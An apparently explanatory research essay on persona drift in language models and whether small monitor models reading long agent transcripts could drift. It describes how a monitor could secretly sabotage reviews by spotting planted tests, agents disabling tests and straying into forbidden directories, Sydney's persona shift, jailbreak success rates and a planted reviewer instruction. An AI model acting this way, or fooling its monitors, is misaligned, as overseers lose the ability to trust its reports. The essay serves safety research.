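# Persona drift in weak models that read long, adversarial or unusual transcripts

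## What is persona drift, and why would it matter in a model that reads transcripts?

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer chatbots train their models to continue conversations as one character, a helpful and fairly reserved assistant. Persona drift is a change from that default character to another character or manner, caused by the text the model has processed so far, such as a very long session, an emotional conversation or a role-play. Researchers have mostly looked for it in models that hold conversations or carry out tasks. They have paid less attention to small models that only read the record of a stronger model's work and report whether anything in it looks wrong. That record may be long, hostile or strange.

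A model's *context* is all the text it processes to produce its next output, including its instructions, the conversation so far and any documents. Its length is usually measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An *agent* is a model that acts through tools, for instance by editing files and running commands, and its *trajectory* is the full record of a run, including messages, reasoning, tool calls and results. A *transcript* is a trajectory or conversation given to another model to read. A *monitor* is a model that reads transcripts and reports whether the behaviour in them is acceptable. A *weak model* is one clearly less capable than the agent whose work it reads, so whether a model counts as weak depends on the agent.

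### Where the Assistant persona comes from

Training starts with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that good prediction requires modelling the people in the text. Their example is a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. The same applies to a forum thread or a politician's speech. The resulting *base model* can write in many voices and has no default one.

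A base model is awkward to use. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* explains that, given the question "What's the capital of France?", a base model may well continue with a list of similar questions, because such lists are common on the internet. If the question is formatted as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, the model will write the assistant's answer. Post-training then adjusts the model so that the answers in the assistant's turns are the ones its developer wants. According to Marks and colleagues, post-training selects and refines one character, the *Assistant persona*, from those the model learned in pre-training.

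There is decent evidence for this picture. When researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models also began to express wishes to harm people. That is hard to explain if training only teaches habits, and easier to explain if it shifts the model's estimate of what sort of character is speaking. The broader change disappeared when the training prompts openly asked for insecure code. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) also reports that internal directions for character traits exist within the first 0.22% of the pre-training of OLMo-3, an open model, and remain largely effective after post-training. Still, *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) calls the idea a hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete it is. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion piece, raises the concern that longer and heavier post-training may make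 future models less persona-like.

If the account is roughly right, drift is unsurprising. The model still predicts text, and everything in its context is evidence about who is speaking. Understanding AI describes the resulting loop, in which a reply that does not fit the Assistant stays in the context and makes more such replies likely. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) identifies a direction inside three open models that measures closeness to the Assistant persona, and concludes that post-training only loosely tethers a model to that persona.

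Whether a model's persona has drifted depends on the definition used. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* defines a persona by the traits, values and style that persist across everything one speaker writes, and allows that the same person writes formally at work and casually with friends. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines drift more practically, as a change in the observable manner of a model's responses compared with its responses in a matched reference context, and makes no claim about any hidden state. If a model that normally disclaims all preferences names Python as its favourite language after hours of debugging, it has drifted by the practical definition, but by the other it may be the same character in a more relaxed setting. A good deal of the evidence on drift is about manner because manner is much easier to measure than values, and a change of manner need not come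 with worse judgement.

### Bing Chat in February 2023

The best-known early case involved a chatbot that Microsoft built into its Bing search engine and opened to a limited group of testers. Roose (2023), in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, describes a two-hour chat with it. At first the chatbot stayed in character, giving its name as Bing, declining to reveal its internal code name, and saying there was no rule it wished to change. Roose then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self" and asked the chatbot to describe its own, as unfiltered as possible. It wrote that it was tired of being a chat mode and wanted to be free. About an hour in, it said that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with him. For much of the next hour it kept returning to this, even when he tried to change the subject.

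When Roose asked for help buying a garden rake, the chatbot gave him sensible advice and a set of links, then declared its love again. It could still do its ordinary job while its persona was far from the default, so a monitor's competent answer to a routine question is poor evidence that its persona hasn't shifted.

In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first seven days of testing, Microsoft wrote that the Bing chatbot could become repetitive or give responses outside its "designed tone" in sessions of 15 or more questions. It explained that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. According to a follow-up post in the same series, Microsoft then capped chats at 5 turns a session and 50 a day, and had users clear the context after each session. The caps had little effect on users, since only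 about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft soon raised the session limit to six turns and planned to raise it further.

Only the borrowed tone is persona drift in the sense used here; losing track of which question is current is a different problem. Roose had also asked for a dark character, so some of what he got was role-play he had requested. Microsoft's chief technology officer told him that the chat's length and wide range may both have contributed, and a single conversation can't separate the two. The chatbot was a preview product from 2023, so the severity of the episode is no guide to current models. Conversations can also now run far past the five-turn limit. The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues collected range from 28 to 2,484 user turns.

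### Other failures that look like drift

*Goal drift* is an agent's departure from its assigned objective. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, give the example of a coding agent with permission to change certain files that gradually expands its work into forbidden directories. It can do this while keeping the persona of a polite assistant. Persona drift also happens without goal drift, as when Sydney stuck to the task of finding a rake.

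*Belief shift* is a change in a model's stated opinions or choices after its context has grown. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, write it as a move from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is a question, y the answer, ∅ an empty context and c the accumulated text. For example, a model might give different answers about whether it supports gun control before and after reading a long political book. Its answer can change without its character changing, just as people can change their minds and remain recognisably themselves. A monitor might come to accept a shortcut because the agent has justified it repeatedly over two hundred pages.

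*Loss of information* in long contexts means that a model fails to use something the context contains. Suppose an agent deleted a test with one command among ten thousand lines of output, and the monitor overlooks that line. The monitor's persona may be unchanged. Ding and colleagues try to remove such length effects from their measurements by comparing each real session with meaningless filler of equal length.

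Persona drift also differs from *obedience to planted instructions*, which security researchers call prompt injection. For example, a monitor might mark a session as safe because a comment in one of the agent's files instructs automated reviewers to do so. A model fully in its Assistant persona could make this mistake, since following instructions is a large part of what assistants do. Drift requires no instruction. In Arike and colleagues' experiments on goal drift, agents read discouraging news stories and emails from unhappy stakeholders. None of these told the agents to change their goal, but every model still drifted from its objective to some degree.

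Marks and colleagues suggest that some bizarre outputs come from a model that is still playing the Assistant but doing it badly, like an author without the skill to write the intended character well. They cite Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 and then began its answer with "No". A weak monitor will therefore produce some strange verdicts even without persona drift, which makes drift harder to diagnose.

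Any of these causes can produce a wrong verdict, and the verdict alone rarely shows which one did. The cause matters because the remedies differ. For example, shortening a transcript helps against lost information but would do little about a planted comment that remains in the shortened version.

### The case for trusting a weak model

Strong agents produce far more text than people can read, so the natural choice is to have another model read it, but then we need a reason to trust that model. Direct evidence about a model's aims is very hard to get, so in practice the case for trusting it rests mostly on its apparent inability to scheme well. This makes a weak model the obvious first overseer.

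To sabotage its job in secret, a monitor would have to keep a hidden aim from one run to the next, work out which transcripts its developers had planted as tests, behave well on those, and recognise the few real cases where a false "acceptable" served its aim. A model that can't do these things when researchers try to elicit them probably isn't doing them in deployment. This is a fairly good argument that a model isn't plotting, and it is stronger for weaker models.

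It covers only failures that need a plan, though. A monitor can overlook the decisive line, or accept the agent's explanation too readily, without any aim of its own. Persona drift doesn't need a plan either. It requires only a context that makes another character's words more probable than the Assistant's, and that can happen in a weak model as easily as in a strong one, possibly more easily.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) note in *Inherited Goal Drift* that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long contexts currently limits the risk of deception. If this unsteadiness helps make a weak model unlikely to scheme, it is also a reason to suspect that a long context can shift the model's persona. This is a guess about personas based on a remark about goals, and one can drift without the other. Still, the possibility means that evidence that a model is too weak to scheme should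 not automatically raise confidence in its verdicts.

### A small model with a very long transcript

A small, cheap model might monitor a strong coding agent that works overnight on a company's software. The monitor receives a short instruction and the whole transcript, several hundred thousand tokens long, and must judge whether the agent behaved acceptably. Real sessions can be very long. The one that Ding and colleagues study most closely has 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. If the monitor's instructions take up 300 tokens and the transcript 300,000, about 99.9% of its context is text written by people and another model.

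Midway through the transcript, the agent disabled a failing test and described this as tidying up. A monitor that is still in its Assistant persona and following its instruction ought to flag that. A monitor that has drifted might write its report in the agent's brisk voice, treat the disabled test as something "we" do under a deadline, and let it pass. It might also pick up the voice but still flag the test, in which case the drift would be real but nearly harmless.

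How likely any of this is depends on the model's role in the transcript. When a model takes part in the conversation, as Bing Chat did, its own earlier replies make up much of the context, and the tendency of one odd reply to lead to another can be at its strongest.

A model can also continue another model's trajectory, with the other model's messages presented in its context as its own. Menon and colleagues tested this in a simulated stock-trading job. Several newer models kept to their assigned goal for 30 steps when they worked from the start. When they instead took over after 30 steps by GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model that had strayed from the goal, some of them kept straying, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. The experiment measured goal drift rather than persona drift, and stronger models took over from a weaker one, whereas the monitor is a weaker model reading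 a stronger model's transcript.

The monitor itself *reads the trajectory as quoted material*, which it has to judge rather than continue. Geng and colleagues' reading condition comes closest to this, although their models read political texts that didn't involve an agent at work.

These positions can overlap. A model receives a single sequence of tokens, and only formatting and instructions mark part of it as quotation. If the operator cuts a long transcript into pieces and asks for a running verdict, the monitor's earlier verdicts enter its context, and it is partly a participant again. A monitor that reads once and answers in a line has almost no output of its own to build on, so it should be less prone to drift than a chatbot two hours into a conversation. No published experiment appears to have measured persona drift in a weak monitor directly. Even the coding-session excerpts that Ding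 and colleagues gave their models were only about 30,000 characters long, a few per cent of the transcript in this example.

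## What changes inside a model when its persona drifts?

A change in a model's manner must come from a change in the computation behind its replies. A model processes each token through a stack of layers, and after each layer it holds a list of several thousand numbers for that token, called an *activation*. Earlier research found that some kinds of behaviour, such as refusing a request, correspond to directions in the space of these lists. A model refuses more as its activations move further along the refusal direction. Lu and colleagues looked for a similar direction for the Assistant persona in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (27B means 27 billion parameters).

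### Building the Assistant Axis

The researchers started with a list of 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive. Each role had five *system prompts*, which are instructions that come before a conversation, and the models answered the same 240 questions under each one, for 1,200 responses per role. One question was how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, which a diplomatic character and an acerbic one should answer differently. The researchers also collected 1,200 responses from each model's default persona, using the same questions with a neutral system prompt such as "Respond as yourself" or none.

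Models don't always play the role they are given, so another model, gpt-4.1-mini, sorted the responses by whether the speaker had fully taken on the role, had shown some of it while still identifying as an AI, or had not taken it on. Lu and colleagues discarded the last group. For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the tokens of the remaining responses to get a *role vector*. Averaging over hundreds of answers should remove most of what is specific to any one question and leave what the answers have in common, which is the character. Full and partial performances of a role gave separate vectors, so each model ended up with between 377 and 463 of them.

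The next step was principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which points vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. In all three models, the first component had characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan towards one end and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant towards the other. For any two models, the roles' similarities to this component had a correlation above 0.92. The default Assistant lay near one end of the component, 3% of the way in from the most extreme role, but well inside the range on the other leading components.

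This suggested that the main way in which personas differ, inside these models, is in how much they resemble the Assistant. Lu and colleagues then defined the *Assistant Axis* directly, as a subtraction:

v = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of all the fully played role vectors)

At the middle layer, v and the first component point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.71, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The paper recommends the subtraction to anyone repeating the work, because the first component might measure something else in another model.

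To find where a response falls on the axis, one *projects* its activation onto v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry, adding the products and dividing by the length of v. Suppose activations had only two numbers, the Assistant's average was (6, 2) and the average role was (2, 5). The axis v is the difference between them, (4, −3), which has length 5. The Assistant's average projects to (6×4 − 2×3)/5 = 3.6 and the average role to (2×4 − 5×3)/5 = −1.4. A reply with the activation (3, 4) projects to 0, which is most of the way from the Assistant's average to the average role.

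The axis leaves much of the variation in a model's activations unexplained. On ordinary chat replies, all the persona components together explained only 19% to 34% of it, and the rest probably reflects a reply's topic and sentence structure. The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Lu and colleagues fed the same responses to the base version of Gemma and found a nearly identical first component. When they steered base models towards the Assistant end of the axis and had them complete the phrase "My job is to", the completions more often described supportive professionals such as therapists and consultants.

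Evaluators, reviewers and examiners sit at the Assistant end, which is mildly encouraging for a monitor. A monitor's job is to review, so its assigned role at least doesn't pull it away from the default persona.

### Pushing a model along the axis

To test whether v influences the persona or merely correlates with it, Lu and colleagues *steered* the models by adding a multiple of v to the activation of every token at a middle layer as the model wrote. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as debugger and lawyer, and asked questions like "What is your name?" Models usually accept these roles while still calling themselves an AI.

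Qwen, Gemma and Llama took on new identities more often as they were steered further from the Assistant. In the role of a debugger, Qwen gave its name as Qwen without steering. With steering, it described itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than a decade of experience, and with stronger steering, as a coder called C-17 who prayed to the god of the code. Qwen tended to invent human identities and Gemma nonhuman ones, while Llama did both about equally. Under the strongest steering, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose.

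Steering the other way, towards the Assistant, made models harder to jailbreak. The researchers tested 1,100 *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, here by assigning it a persona willing to help with something harmful. Without steering, the models gave harmful answers to between 65% and 89% of them, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received the question alone. Steering cut the rate significantly, mostly because the models redirected their answers to something harmless rather than refusing. Activation capping, a remedy that keeps activations within the Assistant's usual range, relies on the same effect.

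When researchers steer a model by adding a vector, the vector can shift later activations along a persona axis simply because it already points partly that way. *Many Are My Names* (2026), whose axis between the Assistant and other personas is similar to Lu and colleagues', controls for this by estimating how far randomly chosen features with the same alignment would move the model and comparing the results. Lu and colleagues' steering tests don't have this problem because the researchers judged the text that the models wrote. Their results are good evidence that movement along the axis can change a persona, but they don't show that every natural change of persona involves such movement.

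### Which conversations move a model

To observe drift without steering, Lu and colleagues had stronger models play the user in conversations with the three open models. They ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four domains: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk, and philosophy about AI. The simulated users had backstories and topics to discuss, and the open models had no system prompt.

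The models moved slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed in the Assistant's range. They moved far towards the other end in therapy-like and philosophical conversations. This held for all three models tested, no matter which of three models played the user.

The researchers then asked what determined a model's position at a given moment. They turned 15,000 user messages into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and used regression to predict the position of the reply that followed each message. R², the share of the variation that the regression explained, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change in position since the previous reply.

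The low second figure is roughly what one should expect if the model's position follows the latest message, so it doesn't imply that messages have little effect. Each message in a philosophical conversation resembles the one before, so the position would be low every time and the differences from turn to turn would be mostly noise. If each troubling message instead pushed the model a step further from wherever it was, the message should predict that step fairly well, but it doesn't.

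Conversation length alone seems to be a weak cause of drift. Fifteen turns about code leave a model roughly where it started, and more conversation can bring a drifted model back. In one case, Lu and colleagues told Qwen at the outset to play an information broker who helps with insider trading. Its projection fell, then fell further when the user asked about the broker's background and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these requests for explanations, the projection returned to the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical questions.

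I would not conclude from this that length is harmless. A user's tenth message depends on the nine exchanges before it, so length can matter by making possible messages that people rarely open with, such as telling a chatbot that it is the only one who understands them. Fifteen turns is also short. Ding and colleagues found substantial drift in some models after excerpts from real coding sessions. In an extension to 23 models from 10 organisations, both reasoning and non-reasoning models included strong and weak drifters. They measured the models' manner rather than their activations, so their results and the earlier ones can both be right. Real sessions may also contain things that simulated coding users leave out, such as frustration and banter.

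Projections onto the Assistant Axis also need careful interpretation in long contexts, because the axis comes from answers to single questions. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a direction's meaning can change as a conversation goes on. They fitted a direction in Gemma 3 27B that separated true from false answers to simple yes/no questions, then replayed a conversation about whether the model was conscious. The direction still sorted answers to basic science questions correctly. But for questions related to the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences, false answers now scored as more factual than true ones. Steering along a direction could also have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They didn't test the Assistant Axis, but a projection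 onto it 200,000 tokens into a transcript may not mean the same thing as one at the start.

### Distance from the Assistant and harmful answers

A model that has moved along the axis has not necessarily become worse. To measure how drift relates to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues combined the 275 roles with 10 harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns at varying distances from the Assistant. They followed each with 440 harmful requests, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further a model's first reply lay from the Assistant, the more often it then gave harmful answers, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52.

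Squaring those figures gives the share of the variation that position accounts for, about 15% to 27%. The rest depends on other things, especially which character the model has moved to. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. The axis measures how little a persona resembles the Assistant but doesn't capture most of its other qualities. In the two-number example, replies with the activations (3, 4) and (6, 8) both project to 0, although they are far apart.

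Personas near the Assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers, while Anthropic's summary of the study describes substantial rates for some distant personas but not all. A reading close to the Assistant is therefore more informative than a distant one, which could also come from a well-behaved persona. Harm in this test meant helping someone do something dangerous. The study did not measure how well a model reviews someone else's work.

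### Fading attention to the instructions

The axis shows where a model is, but not why a context moves it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) offered an early explanation in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B talk to each other under different system prompts, such as one to always reply in French. In each of eight rounds, they replaced one copy's message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the other copy's answer still followed its system prompt. Across 200 of these conversations, the copies gradually stopped following their own instructions and began to follow their partner's. GPT-3.5 followed its instructions more consistently, but its score still fell by about 10%.

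Li and colleagues looked for the cause in *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. A model has many attention heads, and in each of them the newest token, number t, gives every token i up to that point a weight α(t, i). The weights add up to 1. The share that goes to a system prompt of s tokens is

π(t) = α(t, 1) + α(t, 2) + … + α(t, s)

If an attention head spread its attention evenly, the prompt's share would equal s/t, where s is the prompt's length and t is the number of tokens so far. A 100-token prompt would have a 10% share at token 1,000 and 2.5% at token 4,000, regardless of who wrote the text in between. In LLaMA2-7B, however, Li and colleagues found that the share stayed almost flat while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. The drop seemed to come mostly from the other speaker's text and very little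 from the model's own.

Li and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. The vectors that represent tokens tend to lie in a narrow cone within a high-dimensional space. In a simplified model, they prove that if the system prompt's vectors lie in such a cone, and attention maps the cone into itself, everything the model then generates stays in a slightly wider version of it. Another speaker's words can lie outside the cone and widen it further. If those words were random vectors in D dimensions, then after 4D + 2 log(1/η) of them the cone would fill the whole space with probability at least 1 − η. For the 8,192 dimensions of the 70B model and η = 0.01, that is about 32,800 tokens. This figure isn't a forecast, because real messages are far from random and the proof leaves out the parts of the network that aren't attention. But the result illustrates why text from outside could crowd out an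 instruction when the model's own text doesn't.

The causal evidence is weaker. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they only observed fading attention and drift occurring together. They also tried raising the attention share π to the power k, for k between 0 and 1, so that with k = 0.5 a share of 4% becomes 20%. For the same loss on a general knowledge test, the modified models followed their prompts at least as well as models given two other remedies. But increasing attention to an instruction would probably help even if something other than fading attention had caused the drift.

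This research is now mostly of historical interest for persona drift. The models date from 2023, and a model that stops using French has failed to follow an instruction rather than changed character, though *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) and others cite the result as persona drift. Fading attention explains why a model stops following its own instruction better than it explains why the model adopts its partner's.

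### Inference about who is speaking

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it were estimating which character is speaking. Let c be some persona, c′ everything else, and x the context. Bayes' rule gives the odds that the speaker is c, in logarithms:

log [p(c|x) / p(c′|x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x|c) / p(x|c′)]

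The first term on the right is the model's starting belief, which training has set. The second is the evidence in the context. If the context contains N examples of the persona at work, one might expect the evidence to grow in proportion to N. Earlier work found that each further example counts for less, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as N to the power 1 − α. Steering with strength m adds a constant amount. Their full equation is

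log odds = a·m + b + γ·N^(1−α)

where b is the starting belief and a, γ and α are constants fitted to each model and persona. The probability of answering in character is the logistic function of the log odds, which gives an S-shaped curve. The persona takes over when the log odds reach zero, at

N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

Some invented values show how this behaves. Take b = −6, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering.

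| Examples in context (N) | Log odds | Probability of the new persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% |
| 9 | −3 | 5% |
| 25 | −1 | 27% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% |
| 49 | 1 | 73% |
| 81 | 3 | 95% |

The model's persona barely changes for a long time, then switches within a few dozen examples. The crossover comes at 36 examples without steering, at 16 if steering adds 2 to the log odds, and at 64 if it subtracts 2.

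Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. They filled its context with up to 128 exchanges in which a user asked whether the assistant would say a given statement, and the assistant answered yes or no as a psychopath, a narcissist or a moral nihilist would. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour under steering strengths not used to fit it, and at 0.97 with the observed crossover points. Two other models of similar size gave comparable results. Llama-3.1-70B followed the same equation but changed over much faster, often after only a few examples. If that holds generally, larger models pick up a character from their context faster than smaller ones, so weak models don't necessarily drift more.

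I find this account the most convincing of the three, with some reservations. An equation with four adjustable constants can fit many S-shaped curves, so the high correlations are better evidence for the shape of the change than for the claim that models literally perform Bayesian inference. The equation also describes averages over many runs better than it describes single runs. It handles one alternative persona at a time, and every example in these persona experiments pointed the same way, whereas a real session mixes ordinary assistance with the occasional odd remark. The examples were also presented as the model's own earlier answers, which makes them unusually direct evidence about its persona.

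### Where the accounts predict different things

The accounts are partly compatible, since the axis measures a position and either of the other two accounts could explain movement along it. But they differ on several points.

Lu and colleagues' models had no system prompt, yet they still drifted when users talked about their feelings or about machine consciousness, so fading attention to a system prompt can't be the reason. The models could instead be inferring their character from the context. That requires only a default character, which training supplies, and a context that fits another character better.

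Neutral text also helps test whether drift comes from weakened attention to the system prompt or from evidence for a new character. Long stretches of meaningless filler from someone else should weaken attention to the prompt, but they contain no evidence for a new character. In Ding and colleagues' study, real coding sessions made some models drift more than such filler did, so content contributes something that length does not. They also found that *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary, doesn't reliably bring the default manner back. This counts somewhat against the attention account, because a shorter context should give the system prompt a larger share of attention again. It fits the evidence account better, since a summary can easily preserve evidence about who is speaking.

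The inference account is less able to explain the influence of recent messages. In Bigelow and colleagues' equation, evidence builds up over the whole context and each new example adds less than the one before, so a single message late in a long session should have little effect. Lu and colleagues' regression suggests that the latest message has a large effect. However, the regression did not compare the effect of the latest message with that of the earlier conversation, which usually resembles it. The information broker needed several ordinary requests to return to the Assistant's range, which looks more like accumulation. Giving models the same final message after very different histories and comparing their positions on the axis would help show how much the history matters.

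The timing should also differ. Drift caused by inference should appear suddenly after a long period of little change, while drift caused by attention dropping a little at every turn would probably be gradual. The published curves along the Assistant Axis can't show which happens, because they average up to 100 conversations, and many sudden changes at different points average out to a smooth slope.

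For a monitor, the accounts imply different dangers. If attention is the main cause, a short instruction followed by a very long transcript is close to the worst case. The monitor would lose track of its criteria, and repeating the instructions after the transcript should help. If inference is the main cause, the danger is that the model treats the agent's words as evidence about itself. Presenting those words as a quotation may protect it. Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation written by another model changed Gemma's internal directions when they replayed it as Gemma's own, while a science-fiction story clearly framed as a story had a much weaker effect.

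A request to review something is a bounded task, and bounded tasks keep models near the Assistant. But a monitor's latest message usually contains the whole transcript too, and nothing in Lu and colleagues' 15,000 messages was much like that, so the regression offers little reassurance about monitors. None of these studies measured where a small model's activations lie after it has read such a transcript. That experiment would be fairly easy to run with an open model.

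## How do emotional, role-play and unusual inputs shift a model?

Emotional and philosophical conversations moved Lu and colleagues' models furthest from the Assistant, but those models were taking part in the conversations, while a monitor would mostly just read emotional material. Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*. They gave GPT-4 short accounts of traumatic events and then had it fill in an anxiety questionnaire designed for people.

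### An anxiety questionnaire for GPT-4

The questionnaire covers how someone feels at the moment rather than in general. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", with answers from 1 ("Not at all") to 4 ("Very much so"), so totals run from 20 to 80. For people, a total up to 37 counts as little or no anxiety, and 45 or more counts as high anxiety.

The researchers sent GPT-4 each item in a separate prompt. At baseline, the prompt contained only instructions and the item. In the second condition, one of five first-person trauma narratives, each about 300 words long, came before the item. The narratives covered events such as a car accident, a natural disaster and an attack by a stranger. In the third condition, GPT-4 received both a narrative and a mindfulness exercise of similar length.

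GPT-4's average score was 30.8 at baseline, 67.8 after the narratives and 44.4 when a relaxation exercise was also present. A military narrative had the largest effect, with an average score of 77.2, which was still 61.6 with the exercises. Neutral texts served as controls. A passage about two-chamber legislatures raised the score less than any of the narratives, and an extract from a vacuum cleaner manual lowered it less than any of the exercises. This suggests that the score depended on the content of the text, not just on the addition of a few hundred words.

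This is relevant to monitors because text that GPT-4 had only read changed how it described itself. GPT-4 had no earlier replies in its context, so one odd reply leading to another can't explain the result.

The nature of the change is less clear. Ben-Zion and colleagues use "anxiety" as a metaphor and don't claim that GPT-4 feels anything. Their prompts put a first-person account of terror just before a first-person statement such as "I am tense", so GPT-4 could get a high score by answering as the narrator. The total scores can't distinguish this from a change in GPT-4's default character. Third-person narratives would have helped to separate the two explanations.

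A questionnaire can also miss drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models gave stable answers to direct questions about their assigned persona while their spontaneous behaviour in conversation moved away from it. A monitor might therefore describe itself as calm and impartial but write its reports in a different manner.

An earlier study cited by Ben-Zion and colleagues gives some support for the effect in other models. Six of the 12 models it tested answered anxiety questionnaires consistently, and all six scored higher after anxiety-inducing prompts than after neutral ones. The study also found more biased answers after such prompts, whereas the GPT-4 experiment measured only questionnaire answers. When the University of Zurich announced the GPT-4 results, it listed other models, longer conversations and effects on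 performance as open questions. The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the questionnaire item came almost directly after the text, whereas in a real transcript hundreds of pages might separate a distressing passage from the monitor's verdict.

### Distress after repeated failure

*Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) examined what models write under pressure rather than how they rate themselves. The researchers gave nine models impossible number puzzles, simple factual questions and ordinary user requests, then rejected every answer, often with only "No, that's not right. Try again." Another model scored 4,000 replies from each of the nine on a scale of 0 to 10, based on the most negative expression in the reply. A score of 5 or more meant strong distress, such as claiming to be going insane.

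In the eight-turn puzzle conversations, Gemma 3 27B showed strong distress more than 70% of the time. Every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families stayed below 1%. Gemma's average distress score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and some of its replies broke down into capital letters, fragments and crying emojis. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised in extreme terms but remained coherent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote an occasional "ugh" at most, and GPT-5.2 remained almost entirely technical. These models date from 2025, but Soligo and colleagues note that Google's safety report on the later Gemini 3 Pro describes the model using a table-flipping emoticon when frustrated.

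The difference between families seems to come from post-training. When the researchers had base models continue the same partly written replies, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo showed similar levels of distress. Post-training lowered the level in Qwen and OLMo but raised it in Gemma. From a neutral opening, the chat version of Gemma produced strong distress in 6% of its continuations, compared with 2% for its base version and none for the chat versions of Qwen and OLMo. Gemma's post-training may have produced an Assistant that reacts badly to criticism. If so, its breakdowns are partly the Assistant's default behavior under pressure and not entirely a drift away from that persona, though the change in manner is large either way.

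Soligo and colleagues also varied what Gemma saw, using the impossible puzzles:

| What the conversation contained | Average distress score | Share of replies with strong distress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rejections and Gemma's own earlier replies | 5.5 by turn 8 | over 70% |
| The same history, pasted into a single message | 5.7 by turn 8 | 77% |
| Rejections, with Gemma's earlier replies removed | rose from 1.7 to 3.4 | about 14% by turn 5 |
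| "Continue" or "Okay" in place of rejections | about 1.7 throughout | negligible |

Being stuck on a puzzle for many turns had little effect on Gemma's distress by itself. Rejection raised it somewhat, and rejection combined with Gemma's own unhappy replies raised it much more.

The single-message version is the most relevant to a monitor because it presents the history as a block of text, much like a transcript. Gemma reacted just as strongly to it. However, the message introduced the earlier replies with "Previously you responded", so Gemma was still reading about its own failures. The chat format therefore isn't necessary for distress, but it's unclear whether the same text would have this effect if it described another model's failures.

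Training reduced the problem much more than reassurance did. Telling Gemma that it was naturally calm, and encouraging it after every rejection, lowered its average score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still reached 5. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one of two answers to the same question. Training on only 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies cut the average share of strongly distressed replies across their tests from 35% to 0.3%, without lowering scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. Ordinary training on 650 calm replies didn't work.

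The trained model was better at staying calm than at calming down. When it continued a reply that was already extremely distressed, 38% of its continuations still scored 5 or more, and none of the models recovered consistently. This would matter mainly for a monitor that gives running verdicts.

### Two models talking without a human

When two models talk to each other, nobody is there to bring the conversation back to ordinary requests. The best-known result comes from Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, more than 90% of conversations between two copies of Claude moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to sparse, symbolic messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor. One proposed explanation is that each copy replies slightly more warmly than the other did, so a small bias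 grows over many turns.

*Attractor States* tests whether other models have their own end states. Two copies of the same model, or two different models, debated 20 controversial topics, such as the death penalty and school uniforms, for 20 turns each. The researchers converted every reply into an embedding and subtracted the average for its topic, so that the result reflected more of how the models wrote and less of what they wrote about. They then compared the resulting embeddings of the final replies.

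Conversations between copies began in a shared region and moved towards regions typical of each model. To measure how distinct these regions were, the researchers calculated, for each model A,

S(A) = (average squared distance from A's final replies to those of the nearest other model) / (average squared distance of A's final replies from their own centre)

They treat values above 1 as evidence of separation, and every model scored between 1.50 and 4.08. But the score can never fall below 1, and two models with identical sets of final replies would score 2. This is because the average squared distance between two sets of points equals the sum of both sets' spreads and the squared distance between their centres, so the numerator always includes the whole denominator.

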